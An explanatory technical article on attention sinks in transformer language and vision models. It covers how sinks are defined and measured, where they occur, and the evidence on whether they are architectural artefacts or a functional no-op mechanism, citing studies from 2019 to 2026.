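# Attention sinks in transformers: artefact or functional mechanism?

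## How attention works and what an attention sink is

An attention sink is a token position that receives a large share of attention from many other positions. Sinks occur in transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models and many image models. In a language model, the sink is usually the first token of the text. This token often means little by itself, yet in some models it receives more than half of all attention. Researchers disagree about whether sinks are a by-product of one formula in the architecture or something the trained network needs. The answer affects how far anyone can trust attention maps, which show which words a model attends to.

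### The attention computation

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) in front of the text. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns this total into a score for each item in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

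The attention part consists of heads that work side by side. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, while the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 126 layers of 128 heads. A head takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream at position *i* and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The head then compares the query at *i* with the key at each available position *j*. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights:

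$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The output of the head at position *i* is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The model joins the outputs of all heads in the layer, multiplies them by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at *i*.

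The limit *j* ≤ *i* in both sums is the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Models that generate text need this mask because without it they could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. BERT, Google's 2018 language model for analysing text, and standard vision transformers have no causal mask. In these bidirectional models, the sums run over the whole input.

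Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head can move attention between positions but cannot reduce the total. Each position contributes its weight times its value vector to the output, so even a position with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is very short. Studies of sinks therefore usually report the length of the value vector (the value norm) alongside the attention weight.

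Because the formula contains an exponential, a modest lead in score is enough to make a token a sink. If one token in a text of 64 scores 5 points higher than the others, which all score the same, it receives about 70% of the attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same lead gives it only about 13%, so a sink needs a larger lead to keep its share in longer texts.

### Defining and counting sinks

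The most common measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They speak of a sink at the first token when its weight far exceeds the weight of any other token, for queries across the text. To count such cases they average, within each head, the attention that all *T* positions give to the first one. A head counts as a sink head if this average exceeds a threshold ε, and the sink rate is the share of sink heads among all heads of the model:

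$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{i1}^{(\ell,h)} > \varepsilon \right]$$

*L* is the number of layers, *H* is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, Gu and colleagues measured sink rates of 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, changed the rate very little in most of the models they compared.

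The threshold is a convention. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best one, and they chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and the result does not depend too much on the length of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of ε = 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family and reports sink rates of 46% for the 8B model, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model. The 8B model's rate is far below the 99% found for the very similar LLaMA3-8B, probably mostly because of the higher threshold, although the prompts and the model version also differ. Sink rates can therefore be compared within a study but hardly at all between studies.

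The average also depends on which positions are included, because positions near the start have few others to attend to, which raises the average in short texts. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) leaves the first 16 queries out of its main measure and dates the formation of a sink to the first layer where at least half of the heads exceed 0.3. Yang and Song repeated the measurement with 24 combinations of settings, including thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. The median layer of formation stayed at 4 in Qwen2.5 and at 7 in Qwen3, both open models, but ranged from 5 to 8 in GLM-4 and from 6 to 11 in GLM-Z1. These models have sinks under all the settings, but the layer where the sinks are found to begin may depend on the settings chosen.

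*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, uses a different criterion. It requires the total attention a sink receives from all positions to exceed the average over tokens by a set multiple, which can be as large as 1,000. Since the attention from each position sums to one, that average is always one, so with a multiple of 1,000 no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can qualify. The survey also requires that a sink carry little information. This second condition fits most known cases, but it rules out by definition any sinks that pass on content, and experiments should decide whether such sinks exist.

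### Where sinks sit

In language models with a causal mask, the first token is by far the most common attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium the first token is the most attended one for 76% of query-head pairs and receives 52% of all attention. The token does not have to be BOS or make sense in context. When Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA3-8B random tokens, the sink rate was still 91%. It fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models when the input was a single token repeated. In these models, identical tokens at the start of a text all have the same internal state, so the attention spreads over all of them.

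Training can still tie the sink to a particular token. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters under several schemes. Without BOS in the training data, the sink formed at whatever token came first, with a sink rate of 65%. With BOS always in first place during training, the rate rose to 91%. This second model had learned to form its sink only at BOS, so when the researchers removed BOS at test time, the rate dropped to 0.05% and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

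Some models have further sinks later in the text, often at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) located these sinks through massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' residual streams. Their loose criterion is a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Attention concentrates on the tokens that have these values. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the starting token. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break, and in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

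BERT's input opens with a special token, [CLS], and a separator, [SEP], closes each passage. Clark et al. (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that [SEP] receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token segment would receive about 1/64 of it. Heads in the early layers attend more to [CLS], and heads in the deepest layers attend more to full stops and commas.

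In vision transformers, the tokens are small square patches of an image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes outlier patches, about 2% of the total, that appear as sharp peaks in attention maps. They tend to lie in uniform background areas, and their positions vary with the image. In the image generator SD3, a diffusion model, the token that receives the most attention is the first one in less than 0.1% of cases, according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). A sink rate measured only on the first token would miss these sinks.

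### From "null attention" to "attention sink"

Two papers from June 2019 described the pattern under different names. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) examined whether the heads of GPT-2 small follow grammatical relations. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Other tokens appeared to attend to it by default when nothing else was relevant to a head. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis as uninformative.

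Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to [SEP] in BERT can act as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In one head they describe, the direct object of a sentence attends to its verb. This relation doesn't apply to words that are not nouns, and in that head those words mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues supported their speculation with a gradient measurement.

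The current name came four years later, from work on an engineering problem. When a language model writes a long text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with every token. A simple way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent entries. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) showed that this fails badly and that a very small change fixes it.

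Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 entries and measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts a text (lower is better). With the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40, even though those four tokens were tens of thousands of positions back for most of the book. When they replaced the four opening tokens with line breaks, perplexity stayed low at 5.60, so the tokens' meaning evidently did not matter. Position explains this better than the fact that line breaks are themselves frequent sinks, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations in this model only at the starting token.

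Losing the first tokens does so much damage because of how softmax normalizes attention weights. If a sink holds 70% of the weight in a head, removing it takes 70% out of the denominator, and every remaining weight becomes more than three times as large. A head that used to add a weak signal to the residual stream now adds a strong one, and this happens in many heads at once.

The damage varied widely between models. On a longer test text, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with the plain window, 11.88 with one initial token restored, and 9.59 with four. Falcon-7B's perplexity fell only from 17.90 to 12.12. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts did not all open with the same token. Their method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps four initial tokens in the cache, and several model families stayed stable over 4 million tokens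 with it. The experiment shows that a trained model can depend heavily on its sink, but only training experiments can settle whether a model has to develop one.

Xiao and colleagues also proposed a reason why sinks form at the start of the text. Under a causal mask, every later position can attend to the first tokens, while only the positions after a middle token can attend to it. The first tokens are therefore the easiest for training to turn into a sink that all positions can use.

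### What a first-token sink can hold

The causal mask also limits what the most common kind of sink, the one at the first position, can do. At that position the sum in the softmax formula has a single term, the token's own. The weight $\alpha_{11}$ is therefore exactly 1 in every head, and the output $o_1$ is the token's own value vector $v_1$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, point out that attention at this position amounts to the same linear map for every prompt. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so it brings in nothing from other positions either. The same reasoning applies at every later layer.

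The first token's identity therefore fully determines its residual stream, keys and values throughout the network. If a text opens with "The", the first position has the same state whether a recipe or a court judgment follows. If the model always puts BOS first, that state is the same for every text. A first-token sink cannot store a summary of the text, its topic or a later instruction, because information from later tokens never reaches that position.

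In many models, the first token's vector ends up depending little on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% developed massive activations there. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of these tokens then pointed in almost the same direction, even where they had differed before.

The weight on the sink still varies with the text. The sink contributes $\alpha_{i1} v_1$ to position *i*, where the vector $v_1$ is fixed and the weight $\alpha_{i1}$ depends on the query at *i*. A head can therefore add different amounts of the same vector at different positions. Any information in the weight comes from position *i* and the keys that compete with the sink.

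None of this holds for sinks elsewhere. A full stop at position 40 can attend to the 39 tokens before it, so its value vector may contain information about the sentence it ends. [SEP] in BERT and a background patch in a vision transformer can draw on the entire input. Early findings differ on whether they do. Clark and colleagues doubted that [SEP] gathers information about the passage, because more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to [SEP] tokens. Darcet and colleagues found that the outlier patches in vision transformers hold information about the whole image.

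## What "artefact" and "function" can mean

Researchers who call attention sinks an artefact do not always disagree with those who call them functional. "Artefact" may mean that attention weights give a false picture of what a head does, that the sink comes from a replaceable part of the architecture, or that it is a useless leftover of training. "Functional" may mean that one trained model relies on its sink, that sinks help models in general, or that no model could do a given task without one. These claims need different evidence, and several can be true at once.

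### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | What it says about the sink | Test, and the result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | The attention weight misstates what the token contributes. | Set the sink's value vector to zero and keep all weights. The head's output barely changes. |
| Architectural artefact | The sink exists only because of a design choice, and another design would do as well. | Train a model with that choice changed. The sink disappears and performance holds. |
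| Training by-product | The sink does nothing for the model. | Block attention to the sink, both in the trained model and during training. Neither does more harm than blocking other tokens. |
| Functional mechanism | The trained model uses the sink and fails without it. | Block attention to the sink in the trained model. Performance falls by more than it does when other tokens are blocked. |

Setting a sink token's value vector to zero removes only the token's contribution to the attention output. Blocking attention to the token also makes softmax redistribute its weight over the remaining tokens. A researcher who tries only one of these interventions can easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether the sink is functional.

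Whether a sink counts as an artefact or as functional also depends on what the experiment measures. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* blocked the most attended token of each head in the 12th layer of the image generator SD3, which cut that token's average share of attention from about 9.5% to below 0.001%. The sink looks like a by-product when judged by an automatic score for how well the image matches the prompt, because over 553 prompts that score changed by only 0.0005, which is within the margin of error.

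The images did change. In a harsher test, the researchers blocked the same sink token in all heads of the layer and compared the result with blocking a random token. The perceptual distance from the original image was 0.35 for the sink and 0.05 for the random token. When they blocked 10 or 50 tokens, a score trained on human preferences also fell further for sinks than for random tokens. These sinks evidently affect the image, even though SD3 can match the prompt without the strongest of them. The experiment doesn't show whether they help during training, for instance by keeping gradients stable.

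A result for one sink may not hold for another in the same model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) covers language models that also process images and sound. Performance fell to zero when the researchers switched off the residual stream coordinates that mark a token as a sink only at the sink that the language model itself forms, but it stayed close to normal when they did this at the visual sinks.

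### How three of the claims can hold together

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 10% to tokens whose value vectors have length 10. If all the vectors point the same way, the output has length 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09. Setting the sink's value vector to zero reduces the length to 1.00, so the sink supplied only about 8% of the output.

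Without the sink, the other tokens share all the attention and the output grows to length 10, but training has fitted the later layers to an output of about 1. A learned gate that multiplied the output by 0.1 would bring it back to 1 without a sink. The sink in this example is a measurement artefact, an architectural artefact and a functional mechanism.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports the same combination in vision transformers. One group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. Setting these short vectors to zero hardly changed the network's final description of the image, but removing the attention to the sinks was much more disruptive. Giving a sink an ordinary token's value vector was also much more disruptive, which suggests that the model relies on the vector being short.

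In a separate training experiment, gated attention reduced such sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image at similar accuracy, although another kind of sink became more common. These results come from different networks, so no single sink passed all three tests, but they don't suggest that the three claims conflict.

A proof by Fesser and colleagues shows why two of the claims tend to go together. Suppose a head places at least 1 − ε of its attention on a sink *s* and its output is no longer than δ. If the longest value vector has length $V_{\max}$, then

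$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

The other tokens together can cancel at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of what the sink adds, so the sink's contribution can exceed the head's small output by at most that much. If the sink gets 90% of the attention and the output is at most 5% as long as the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can be at most 17% as long as the longest. A head that uses a sink to output almost nothing therefore has to give a large weight to a short value vector, so finding this combination is not evidence that the sink has no function.

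Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it contributes little to meaning or to the task. This definition makes every sink a measurement artefact. It also treats two separate matters as one, which makes it easy to overlook that a token can pass on almost nothing and still be essential to the task through its effect on the other attention weights.

Only "training by-product" and "functional mechanism" exclude each other, and only for the same model and the same measure of performance.

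### Used, useful and necessary

The claim that a model uses its sink is about one set of trained weights. Barbero and colleagues give a clear example in the small model that predicted far worse once they removed BOS. That model used BOS heavily, but BOS was not necessary for predicting well. A second model, trained without BOS fixed in first place, reached almost the same loss on plain text as the first did with BOS. The second model also had a sink, so the comparison cannot show whether a model needs any sink at all.

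Sinks are useful in general if models that can form them do better than otherwise similar models that cannot. Whether this is true may depend on the conditions. Barbero and colleagues trained additional small models on 5 billion tokens each, changing only the length of the training texts. Almost no sinks formed with 128-token texts, but sinks became common with longer ones. All the models reached comparable losses.

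Barbero and colleagues took this as a sign that sinks might be a necessary side effect of training on longer contexts. The result is consistent with that idea, but the experiment has no long-context model without sinks for comparison. It shows when sinks form but doesn't measure how much they help the model.

Necessity is the strongest of the three claims. It means that no model of a given kind can do the task without a sink. A single counterexample refutes it, and no number of trained models with sinks can prove it, because a proof has to cover every possible setting of the weights. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives such a proof for one artificial task. A different attention formula can solve the same task without a sink, so necessity depends on the architecture as well as the task.

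Barbero and colleagues make more than one of these claims. They set out to explain when and why sinks are useful, but also describe the behaviour as "necessary for effective long-context learning". Their experiments mostly test the weaker claims.

### The argument from ubiquity

The case for usefulness often starts from how common sinks are. Barbero and colleagues put it in one sentence: since sinks are widespread and come from gradient descent rather than from explicit design, they "must provide an important mechanism for processing the context". Gradient descent is the training procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Written out in full, the argument has three premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

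1. Sinks occur in a wide range of transformers.
2. Nobody builds them in, and gradient descent produces them.
3. Gradient descent produces a pattern this regularly only if the pattern helps the model.

It follows that sinks help the model.

The sink rates measured in common language models support the first premise well. However, these models are not independent cases, because nearly all of them combine softmax with a causal mask and similar training methods. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention or in models based on Mamba, an architecture that does not use standard attention. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that sinks are widespread among standard softmax transformers.

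The second premise is true in that nobody programs a head to attend to the first token, but model design still strongly influences sinks. In 7-billion-parameter models trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the sink rate rose from 4% to 46% as head size grew from 8 to 128 dimensions.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is also the weakest. Many different settings of the weights can give the same loss, and gradient descent reaches some of them far more often than others. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. In simple classifiers, for example, when many straight lines separate two groups of points without error, gradient descent on a standard loss moves towards the line with the widest margin. Ran-Milo describes the corresponding explanation for sinks, in which the training setup favours them even though equally good solutions without sinks exist.

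Attention sinks should appear in nearly every standard model whether they are useful or training merely tends to produce them, so their frequency is weak evidence for either explanation.

The link between sinks and successful training is ambiguous in the same way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a sink rate of 19% and a perplexity of 11.8 with a very low learning rate, compared with a sink rate of 46% and a perplexity of 10.1 with their standard setting. Sinks may improve prediction, or better training may simply strengthen a pattern that gradient descent favours. A higher sink rate also does not always accompany better perplexity. When the researchers kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time, the sink rate rose to 57%, but perplexity worsened to 10.7.

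The variety of ways models produce sinks is more informative. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 to several interacting parts. One is a constant that each head adds to its queries; setting it to zero cut average attention to the first position from 56% to 25%. Another is the vector that marks a token as first in the text; replacing it with the vector for the second position cut that attention to 2%.

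Other architectures lack one or another of these parts and still form sinks, so no single part of GPT-2 can explain why sinks are so common. The cause is more likely something these architectures share, perhaps a need that softmax creates or a bias in how such models learn. The GPT-2 experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measure how the sink arises, not what the model loses without it.

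A better test would keep the architecture fixed, steer training away from sinks and check whether the model predicts worse. Adding a gate changes the architecture, so if the gated model does as well without sinks, that shows sinks are replaceable, but they may still have been useful in the original design. For Ran-Milo's artificial task, the proof rules out the bias explanation, since no softmax model can succeed at that task without a sink.

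### The same findings in opposite words

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, write that the attention sink is "not an architectural artifact". They see sinks as fixed reference points that let a model compare token vectors. Yet they derive the need for such points from softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one. They also argue that how a model encodes word order determines whether the sink sits at BOS, at several tokens or at both ends of the text.

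A pattern with these causes is a good candidate for an architectural artefact. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention in existing models and did not train any with another attention formula, so their evidence cannot exclude an architectural artefact. They argue instead against the by-product claim, which holds that sinks are meaningless quirks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues use almost the same phrase with the opposite meaning, but they apply "largely an architectural artifact" to the co-occurrence of sinks and massive activations. When they suppressed massive activations by changing how the model rescales its vectors, the sinks remained. They describe the sinks themselves as a "learned workaround" that takes the place of a missing gate. This makes sinks both functional and replaceable, although in their conclusion they again call both sinks and massive activations architectural artefacts.

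Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, say that outliers, meaning attention sinks and unusually large coordinates in the residual stream, are "not pathological artifacts". They think these outliers rescale everything else. Training broke down when they capped residual stream values at 100 in a standard model. Adding a gate to the attention weakened the sinks and slightly lowered the final loss, from 1.964 to 1.957. Their subtitle calls the rescaling "essential", but their gated models show that it does not have to come from sinks.

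Qiu and colleagues hold nearly the same position on sinks as Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Qiu's group stresses that the standard model needs its outliers, while Sun and Canziani's group stresses that a different model would not need them.

The two groups got different results when they replaced normalization, which rescales a token's whole vector, with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no loss of quality, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1. In the 2-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, the same kind of change made training unstable, and the best run ended with a loss of 2.216 instead of 1.964. The model sizes and training settings differ, so it is unclear how far a standard transformer can do without normalization and the outliers that come with it.

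## The no-op account: a way for a head to do nothing

A specialized head, such as the one in BERT that links objects to their verbs, has nothing to contribute at many positions, but softmax still forces it to attend to something. If it spread its attention over ordinary tokens, it would add a mixture of their value vectors to the residual stream. According to the no-op account, the head instead attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing. Su and colleagues describe this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. Researchers have tested parts of the account in trained models and proved one part mathematically.

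### How much a sink can suppress

A head's output cannot be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \|v_j\|$$

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, use this inequality to explain why attention to short value vectors approximates a no-op.

Suppose a sink scores 8 for some query and the other 99 tokens each score 0. The sink gets $e^8/(e^8 + 99)$, or 0.97, of the attention. If its value vector is zero and no other value vector is longer than 10, the output's length is at most about 0.03 × 10, or 0.3. With 9,999 other tokens, the same score gives the sink only 0.23 of the attention. The other tokens share the remaining 0.77, so the limit on the output's length is 24 times as high.

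A no-op that works in a short text can fail in a longer one, because the sink needs a higher score to keep the same share of attention. To keep a share *w* when *n* other tokens score 0, it needs a score of $\ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. Each tenfold increase in *n* adds about 2.3, so the sink in this example would need about 12.6 in the longer text.

### The sink weight as an implicit gate

A head with such a sink behaves as if it had a gate. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show this by splitting the output into the sink *s* and everything else. Let $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}/(1 - \alpha_{is})$ be the weights that the other tokens would have if the sink were not there. Then

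$$o_i = \alpha_{is} v_s + (1 - \alpha_{is}) \sum_{j \ne s} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j$$

When $v_s$ is close to zero, the first term drops out. What remains is ordinary attention over the other tokens, multiplied by the implicit gate

$$G_i = 1 - \alpha_{is}$$

If the sink's value vector is not close to zero, the head also adds a multiple of that vector whenever the gate closes.

With $z_{ij}$ for the score that position *i* gives token *j*, the gate can also be written as

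$$G_i = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_{j \ne s} e^{z_{ij}} - z_{is}\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which gated attention commonly uses for its learned gates. The logarithmic term is a smooth version of the highest score among the other tokens, so the gate opens when some token matches the query well enough to outscore the sink. In the example with 99 ordinary tokens, the gate is 0.03. If one of those tokens now scores 12 and the sink's score stays at 8, the sink's weight falls to 0.02 and the gate rises to 0.98.

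Unlike a learned gate, which depends only on the vector at the current position, the implicit gate also depends on the other tokens, including how many there are. In the text of 10,000 tokens, the implicit gate is 0.77 even though nothing matches the query.

The implicit gate also requires the same query vector to set the sink's score and pick out relevant tokens. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys from several models in two dimensions. In models with standard attention, the queries lay close to the sink's key and most other keys lay far from it. They argue that this leaves less room for telling relevant tokens apart, but the plots do not measure how large this effect is.

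A head can have several sinks, and the gate is then one minus their combined attention weight. This works only for tokens that pass on very little, and Fu and colleagues suggest identifying such tokens by their high attention and low value norm.

### Why averaging to zero is less reliable

A head could output nothing without a sink by spreading its attention evenly so that the value vectors cancel out. Take 100 value vectors of length 10. If they point in independent random directions, their average typically has a length of about 1. If they share a component, which is likely for tokens of one language in one text, that component survives the averaging however many tokens there are. In the worst case, the average has length 10. The sink with a 0.97 share of the attention keeps the output's length below about 0.3 in all these cases.

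The average also changes from text to text, so later layers cannot simply subtract it. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, give a small model in which this problem is easy to see. Their head attends to BOS with score α and to all *M* other tokens with score 0. BOS has the value vector β. Token *k* of the vocabulary occurs $M_k$ times, and each occurrence adds $\xi_k$ to the score of that same token as a prediction. The head's output for vocabulary item *k* is then

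$$\frac{e^{\alpha} \beta_k + M_k \xi_k}{e^{\alpha} + M}$$

Guo and colleagues proved that the loss is minimal whenever $\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha} M_k \xi_k$ for some constant *c*. BOS then exactly cancels the other tokens' contribution, and the head adds the same amount to every vocabulary score, which leaves the predictions unchanged. This holds for every α, including α = 0, where BOS receives no more attention than any other token and the model performs its no-op without a sink.

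The proof assumes that the counts $M_k$ are fixed. In real text they vary, and the value vector of BOS cannot adjust to them because the first position contains no information about later tokens. If the counts differ from those β was fitted to, the error is the difference times $\xi_k$, divided by $e^{\alpha} + M$. A large α makes this error small for every text. This is a plausible reason why the models Guo and colleagues trained ended up with a large α, even though the theory allows any value.

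### Heads that switch on and off

Clark and colleagues provided the first quantitative evidence in 2019, when they measured gradients in BERT. These gradients measure how strongly the training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and from that layer on, the gradients for this attention are very small.

The chain rule shows what such a gradient contains. For a loss *ℒ*,

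$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient with respect to the attention on [SEP] is small if the value vector of [SEP] is short, as the no-op account requires, but also if that vector points in a direction that does not affect the loss, or if the model makes little use of the head at this position. The gradient also measures the effect of changing one attention weight alone, whereas under softmax, more attention to [SEP] means less to other tokens. The result fits the no-op account, but it does not show what happens when the attention goes to other tokens.

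Barbero and colleagues describe a clearer case in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, BOS has the smallest value norm of all tokens and the apostrophe has the largest. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement that makes a large update if the previous token is an apostrophe and is an approximate no-op if it is not. The no-op account predicts both the attention pattern and the value norms, but this evidence comes from a single head. Barbero and colleagues expect even this head to attend less sharply in texts much longer than those the model was trained on.

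Guo and colleagues measured how much head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B (counting from zero) contributes to prediction on two kinds of text. The head attends to various tokens on GitHub code, but almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero raised the prediction loss markedly on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. They call such heads active in one domain and dormant in the other, and they report similar behaviour in many other heads, though the conditions are often harder to describe.

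The comparison rules out the simple alternative that the head attends to the sink because it never learned anything useful. It also shows that the model doesn't need the head on Wikipedia text. It doesn't show that the sink prevents any harm there, since deleting a head has nearly the same effect as closing its gate.

### How training could produce the short value vector

The no-op account requires a token with a short value vector, which nobody builds into a standard model. Guo and colleagues traced how one can arise in an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy, whose texts use 64 different characters. After most characters, the probabilities for the next character depend only on the current one and are taken from Shakespeare's writing. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the text repeats the character before the trigger.

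In a transformer with one head and one feed-forward part, the feed-forward part learned to predict the ordinary characters and the head learned to do the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and to BOS everywhere else. Removing the head left the loss on ordinary characters unchanged but made copying worse than random guessing.

Both parts of the task were nearly solved after 1,000 training steps, but attention to BOS kept rising and the norm of BOS's value vector kept falling. Guo and colleagues attribute this to mutual reinforcement. At an ordinary character, everything the head adds makes the prediction slightly worse, so training moves attention towards the token that adds the least. The more attention this token receives, the more the loss falls when its value vector shrinks further. In their simplified model with a fixed, harmless BOS value, the score of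 BOS grows as half the logarithm of training time, so it keeps rising without limit, but more and more slowly.

They found a similar progression in OLMo-7B, whose developers published its weights from many stages of training. In layer 24, average attention to the sink tokens rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value norms of these tokens fell well below those of other tokens between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The measurements come from one short test sentence, so they support the proposed mechanism but don't show how general it is.

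In the same layer, the sink's score $z_{is}$ varied little when the researchers changed the last token of the sentence. If this score is nearly constant, the implicit gate depends mainly on how well the other tokens match the query, and the sink sets a fixed threshold that a match has to exceed.

### Deleting the sink's value vector

If a sink serves only to absorb attention, a model should work equally well when the sink's value vector is zero. Fu and colleagues tested this in two Qwen3 models by zeroing the first token's value vector and leaving all attention weights alone. In one test they zeroed it in every head, and in the other only in strong sink heads, whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.75. Scores are percentages, and the averages cover nine benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

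| First token's value vector | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.36 | 75.42 | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Zero in strong sink heads | 70.38 | 75.46 | 67.09 | 79.05 |
| Zero in all heads | 64.10 | 50.27 | 65.90 | 74.67 |

In strong sink heads, the deletion made almost no difference to the average scores. This is good evidence that the value vector is null in the heads the no-op account describes.

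Fu and colleagues also call the loss from zeroing all heads negligible. That is roughly right for the larger model, which lost one point on average, but wrong for the smaller one, which lost six. The smaller model lost 25 points on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at about 87.6. Some heads that attend less to the first token evidently do use its value vector, so the no-op account fits the strong sink heads better than it fits first-token attention in general.

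Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion language models with an added sink that cannot pass anything on. These models start from a fully masked text and fill in the masked tokens over many steps. They have no causal mask, and the sinks they form on their own move from step to step. Those sinks have shorter value vectors than other tokens, but not extremely short ones. The mean norm was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in the model LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream.

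Zhang and colleagues converted a small Qwen2.5 model into a diffusion model and added a special token that attends only to itself, though all other tokens can attend to it. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 38.7 to 46.8. When they set the new token's value vector to zero in every layer, the score was 46.9, so the whole gain came from having a place to put attention rather than from the token's content.

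Some of that gain may arise because the original Qwen model had learned to work with a stable sink, which the conversion removed. The sink token also raised seven of eight scores in a model that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, but they tested the zero value vector only in the converted model. They attribute the benefit mainly to less mixing between tokens. A token that absorbs attention and adds nothing would also reduce mixing, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

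### A task that requires a sink

All this evidence concerns models that happen to have sinks. Ran-Milo's proof that sinks are necessary covers every softmax model that can do a certain artificial task.

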